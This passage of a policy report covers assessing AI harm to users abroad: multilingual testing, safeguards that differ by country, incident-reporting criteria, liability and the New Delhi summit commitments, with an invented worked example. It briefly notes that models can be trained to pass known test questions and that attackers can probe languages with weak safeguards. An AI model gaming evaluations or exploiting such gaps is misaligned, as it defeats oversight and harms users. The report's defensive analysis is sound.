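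The Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) notes that the EPA's 2024 analyses found net benefits from adopting vehicle standards, while its 2026 analysis found net benefits from repealing them in three of four scenarios. The analyses differ in more than geography; for example, the later one left out the health effects of other air pollutants. But they show how much a conclusion can depend on what the assessor includes.

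The scope of the carbon estimate changed each time a new president took over from Obama through Trump's second term, because it depended mostly on executive guidance. If a rule on AI assessments left the scope to the regulator, that scope would be just as easy to reverse. Even a statute may not fix the scope if its wording is general, as the EPA's new reading of "air pollution" shows. A legislature that wants developers to count harm abroad would have to write that requirement into the statute.

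## What would an assessment that covers harm abroad contain?

An assessment that covers harm abroad would have seven parts: a statement of whose harm is counted, a map of users, risk scenarios, tests, a table of safeguards that differ by place, an estimate of leakage, and a way to receive incident reports from other countries. Most of these already exist in some form for other purposes. In the worked example, combining them would draw attention to 160 million users whose languages few people test. Fixing the safeguards in those languages could prevent 720 serious harms a year, nine times the 80 counted in the narrowest assessment.

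### Whose harm counts, and where are the users?

The assessment should begin by stating which victims it includes, where they live and whether it gives less weight to harm to some of them. California's SB 53 and the leading developers' frameworks set no geographic limit. But when a definition doesn't mention place, readers can't tell whether the developer estimated deaths in Lagos or simply didn't exclude them. A better statement would list all three totals from the worked example (80, 170 and 1,880), so that each government could use the one it needs.

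An outsider can compare the statement of whom the assessment covers with the calculations that follow. If the developer promises to cover everyone but all its data on how often doctors catch a mistake comes from American hospitals, the estimate is really for the United States.

The map should show users by language as well as by country, because a user in India may write in English, Hindi or Telugu, and safeguards may work in only one of them. OpenAI already publishes a world map of usage, but people in the countries it leaves out may still connect through a VPN. In a credible map, the user counts add up to the company's total, and a separate row covers users whose location is unknown. A large row labeled "other languages" is a bad sign, since in the worked example it could hide all 160 million users of poorly tested languages. The developer of an open-weight model can offer little more than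 download counts and a wide range for the number of users.

### Scenarios from people who know the place

A risk scenario describes who uses the model and in what language, what goes wrong, who is harmed and who might have prevented it. Translating scenarios from English isn't enough. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of tuberculosis. The disease is common in India and much rarer in the West, so a translated health test may contain none of the questions Indian users would ask about it.

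Microsoft and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, developed a set of tests called Samiksha with community health workers in India, who knew which terms people use and how long they want answers to be. But local knowledge is not enough for a scenario that crosses borders. A nurse in Kenya can say which wrong doses a pharmacist would catch, but a scenario about fraud against Kenyans also needs someone who knows how fraudsters abroad operate.

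If scenarios for twenty countries differ only in the names of cities and currencies, they were probably written without help from people who know those countries. A long list of consulted experts proves little unless the developer also says what it changed on their advice. Bhatia and colleagues note that technology companies tend to consult outsiders sporadically and as an afterthought.

### How should a developer choose what to test?

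No developer can test every scenario in every language. Survey statisticians have a rule for dividing a fixed number of tests between groups so that the overall estimate is as precise as possible:

tests for a group ∝ N × √(p(1 − p))

N is the number of users in the group and p is the share of tests the model will probably fail. The square root is largest when p is 50%, so a group gets more tests when its results vary more.

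Suppose that in a small first round, the model fails 3% of tests in the well-tested languages and 20% in the poorly tested ones. The well-tested languages, with 200 million users abroad, would then get about 35% of the tests, and the poorly tested ones, with 160 million, would get about 65%. Allocating tests in proportion to user numbers alone would give 56% and 44%. Either method gives very small languages almost no tests, so each language also needs a minimum number.

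The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten government bodies, completed its first guidance on testing, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, in July 2026. The guidance tells evaluators to calculate how many questions they need, ask each one several times and report the uncertainty. If another AI model grades the answers, people should check a representative sample of the grades. For risk assessments, the guidance suggests using worst-case results, which are useful when a model does well on average but is dangerously weak in a few languages.

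The guidance leaves out much of what an assessment of harm abroad needs. It excludes tests of safeguards, even simple refusal tests, and studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also gives no advice on which languages to test. A developer could follow it closely and still report one average for all languages, the clearest sign that the tests can't show how risk differs by location.

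### Safeguards, leakage and reports from abroad

A table of safeguards should show what the developer has switched on in each place and how well it works there. This invented extract compares country A with country C, where most people speak a poorly tested language:

| Safeguard | Country A | Country C | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained refusals | Refusal rate of 98% | Refusal rate of 60% | Almost no safety training in C's language |
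| Filter against fake nudes | On | Off | Only A requires it |
| Staff who review suspected abuse | Respond within a day | Can't read the language | Cost |

An assessment could include a table of the safeguards that apply in each country. The EU's Code of Practice already requires signatories to tell the AI Office how safeguards differ between versions of a model. X's January 2026 announcement about Grok was a poor disclosure because X didn't list the places where its geoblock applied. Outsiders can check the table by sending the same requests from two countries on the same day.

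Leakage is the hardest part to estimate. The study of American adult websites needed records from many sites and a comparison with states where nothing had changed. A developer could copy this design by restricting a feature in a few countries at a time and buying data on where their users go next. The data would still miss people who switch to an open-weight model on their own computers, so the developer should report a range. A developer that looks only at its own accounts can't distinguish users who left for a competitor from users who stopped, so an estimate of zero based on those accounts is suspicious.

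Under the Code, a developer reports only the incidents it learns of, so a developer that makes itself hard to reach has fewer to report. A good reporting channel would accept reports in the main languages on the user map, from hospitals and police as well as users, and wouldn't require proof of which model was involved. Comparing reports per user across groups can reveal a bad channel. If 40 million users in A send 60 reports and 160 million users of poorly tested languages send 3, the second group probably had trouble reporting. An auditor could also send a test report in Swahili and time the reply.

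### What the wider assessment finds in the worked example

The original example gave a single rate of 5 serious harms per million for all 360 million users abroad. The user map and the tests divide them into two groups:

| Users abroad | Millions | Harms per million | Harms a year | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-tested languages | 200 | 3 | 600 | 600 |
| Poorly tested languages | 160 | 7.5 | 1,200 | 480 |
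| Total | 360 | 5 | 1,800 | 1,080 |

Bringing the rate in the poorly tested languages down to 3 prevents 720 harms. Even if A eliminated every harm its own users cause, it would prevent only 80. If people in A would have suffered 5% of the 720 harms, as in the original example, the reduction spares them 36, almost as many as the 40 that A would prevent with a filter that halved the harm from its own users.

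The result survives large changes to any single assumption:

| Assumption | In the example | Value at which the repair prevents only 80 harms |
|---|---|---|
| Users of poorly tested languages | 160 million | About 18 million |
| Their harm rate before the repair | 7.5 per million | 3.5 per million |
| Share of the gap that the repair closes | 100% | 11% |
| Leakage rate | 0% | 89% |

Several moderate errors together can overturn the conclusion. Suppose weak safeguards cause only half of the gap and a shortage of doctors causes the rest. If the repair fixes half of the safeguard problem, and half of the prevented harm reappears on other services, the net reduction is 720 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 90. If each factor is 0.4 instead of 0.5, the net reduction is about 46.

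The cost of preventing each harm also depends on the number of languages. Suppose repairing one language costs $1 million. If the 160 million users share ten languages, each repair prevents 72 harms, at about $14,000 per harm. If they are spread over 200 languages, each repair prevents 3.6 harms, at about $278,000 per harm. In the 200-language case, a $4 million filter that prevents 40 harms in A would be a better use of money, at $100,000 per harm.

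The conclusion also fails if the model is too weak in these languages to do much harm, as several small models were in Somali. The true rate might then already be below 3, and better refusals would prevent little harm for now.

### Who could share the work?

The network of government institutes is the most obvious candidate. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to the UK government, it was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Members then renamed it to reflect a focus on measurement, and the UK became its coordinator.

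The joint test in ten languages shows how members can divide the work. Singapore ran the tests and wrote the instructions for checking answers, and each institute checked one to three languages, so none needed experts in all ten. But Vij and colleagues explain that the choice of languages depended partly on which ones the institutes' staff spoke. India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil are not members, so whether many widely spoken languages are tested could depend on whether a member institute happens to have staff who speak them.

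*International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in February 2026, lists testing across languages and cultures among the members' areas of consensus, because safeguards may work differently from place to place. But the July guidance gave no instructions for this, and the next round will focus particularly on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

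Mutual recognition would go further than joint tests. If Kenya's institute tested a model in Swahili, regulators in Seoul and Brussels would accept the result instead of ordering their own. They would still make their own decisions about the model, and could ask for a bridging study if the result depended on how local people respond.

For this to work, the institutes would have to score answers consistently and record exactly which model they tested. NAAIMES recommends both, and warns that the same model can perform differently when different companies host it. But its guidance doesn't commit members to accept each other's results. Under mutual recognition, a mistake in one test would also spread to every regulator that relied on it. Independently repeating a sample of the testing would catch some of these mistakes. Japan and Australia each repeated part of the joint test in this way.

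An international regulator could do all this centrally, but the United States opposes the idea. White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralized oversight of AI at the India summit (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Voluntary cooperation between institutes is therefore more realistic for now.

### What did companies promise at the India summit?

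On February 19, 2026, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They are voluntary and cover two subjects, both relevant to a wider assessment:

- **Usage.** Companies will publish anonymized, aggregated findings on how people use AI. According to Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*, the aim is to inform policy on jobs, skills, productivity and economic change.
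- **Languages.** Companies will strengthen tests of AI systems across languages, cultures and uses. Construction World's *India Unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* adds that they will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for underrepresented languages.

In the transcript in Digital Watch's *Announcement of New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments* (2026), Vaishnaw spoke of two commitments and then listed four, which has caused some confusion about how many there are. The last two only repeat parts of the language commitment, emphasizing real-world uses and the Global South.

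The Asia Group's *India's AI Trajectory* (2026), a consultancy's account, lists eleven participants: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and the Indian developers Sarvam AI, BharatGen, Gnani AI and Soket. The list may be incomplete, since Vaishnaw called twelve leaders to the stage. The eleven include Meta, which refused to sign the EU's Code, but no Chinese company.

Neither commitment guarantees the information a wider assessment needs. A company could publish usage by industry without saying which languages people write in. It could measure how accurately its model answers questions in Hindi without testing whether the model refuses harmful requests in that language. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, complained to Nolan that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control. The computer scientist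 Stuart Russell was more positive and hoped the commitments would lead to binding agreements.

It is too early to judge whether companies have kept their promises. The Asia Group reports that the usage findings are due by the next summit, which Switzerland will host in 2027. Companies are expected to report progress through channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework, a voluntary disclosure scheme that grew out of the G7. Microsoft's *We need to act with urgency to address the growing AI divide* (2026) includes plans for stronger multilingual AI, but it can't count as follow-up because Microsoft published it two days before the commitments. Bhatia and colleagues want independent testers and regular publication of detailed results, so that the language commitment doesn't become a box-ticking exercise.

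### When should an incident trigger an international response?

An assessment before release can't anticipate everything, so governments also need to know when to alert each other. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, propose eight criteria, which an assessor applies in order:

1. AI must have helped cause the incident.
2. The incident must be within scope, which excludes military use, for example.
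3. Help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of a model's weights, or a developer's loss of control triggers a response at once, before anyone confirms harm.
4. For other incidents, the assessor decides whether to judge the incident alone or as part of a pattern.
5. The assessor rates the harm on a five-level scale, and severe harm triggers a response.
6. Less severe harm still qualifies if countries have to coordinate to contain it.
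7. Irreversible harm qualifies if its consequences extend beyond the country where it occurred.
8. A near miss leads to an alert if it exposes a poorly controlled risk that other developers or countries share.

Gomez and Machado compared these criteria with the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 and identified three ways reporting rules can miss incidents. If a rule requires confirmed harm, a developer whose model weights have been stolen may have nothing to report until it is too late to prevent the harm. A rule that covers only individual incidents can miss harm that is visible only as a pattern across them. Legal tests, such as whether an incident infringes EU law on fundamental rights, are hard to apply under time pressure.

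Pattern detection matters most for the worked example's 1,200 harms in poorly tested languages. They might occur one at a time in dozens of countries, and no single case would justify an international alert. To detect a pattern, companies and governments must share data and use the same definitions. Even that may not be enough, because Gomez and Machado found that some state-run influence campaigns left no signal in any developer's systems, and that only intelligence agencies and journalists detected them.

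### Who pays when the victim lives abroad?

To find ways to compensate victims, Tran looks to other cross-border risks, including nuclear accidents, vaccine injuries, financial crises and pollution. Several principles might carry over to AI. Under strict liability, a victim doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Channeling directs all claims to one party, so a patient wouldn't have to work out whether the developer or the local chatbot company was at fault. A pooled fund, to which many companies contribute, can pay victims even when nobody can identify the responsible model.

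Private insurance works best when the victims are easy to identify and their losses easy to measure. Large insurers are already testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors. For a disaster on the scale of a nuclear accident, insurers usually pay up to a ceiling and the state may cover some of the rest. Tran questions whether taxpayers should cover some of the losses from an AI disaster, since a private chatbot doesn't clearly provide a public good the way vaccination does.

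Even simple claims are difficult across borders, partly because compensation standards differ and some countries have weak insurance markets. The EU has revised its product liability rules to help people harmed by AI, but it never adopted the separate AI liability directive that the Commission had proposed. Tran doesn't recommend a particular international scheme, because rivalry between governments makes agreement unlikely.

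Liability could give developers a reason to repair safeguards abroad, but only if victims can obtain compensation. Suppose a developer must pay $50,000 for each serious harm. Preventing 720 harms a year would save it $36 million, enough to pay for many repairs. If only one victim in twenty is compensated, the saving falls to $1.8 million. A wider assessment would also help, because insurers and funds need estimates of harm by country to set their prices.

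### Objections to a wider assessment

Cost is less of an obstacle to testing the model than to running experiments with people. Testing 300 prompts in each of 50 languages produces 15,000 answers. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each, the review takes 1,250 hours, which costs very little compared with developing a leading model. Translating the prompts and writing local scenarios add to this. According to UK AISI, France's institute recommends starting with light tests and going deeper only where those tests find a problem. Smaller developers could use prompts that the network has already translated.

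Companies may also object that a map of users reveals their sales strategy. They could give regulators the exact figures and publish only ranges, such as 10 to 20 million users. Outside testers also need secrecy, because a developer that sees the test questions in advance could train its model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect testers particularly poorly. To get reliable results, a regulator should keep some questions secret from developers.

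Security is a stronger objection, because a public list of languages with weak safeguards would also help attackers. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends publishing methods and limitations but withholding details that would enable misuse. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, proposes that the two institutes share some kinds of information with the network, withhold others and decide the rest case by case.

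Secrecy is also risky, because people can't protect themselves from a weakness they don't know about, and attackers can try different languages until they find one in which the model's safeguards are weak. A reasonable compromise would be to tell the developer and the affected governments first, and publish the results once the developer has repaired the fault or a fixed period has passed. Detailed results on biological weapons should stay secret for longer.

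Most of the seven parts would be the same for every regulator, so a developer could prepare one common file, with short annexes for local rules and deadlines. The file would divide the harm by where the user is and where the victim lives, and each government could take the total that its law requires. Developers already file reports under several laws, and another assessment could duplicate that work, but a common file would probably take less work than a separate assessment for every country that copies the AI Act and replaces "Union" with its own name.
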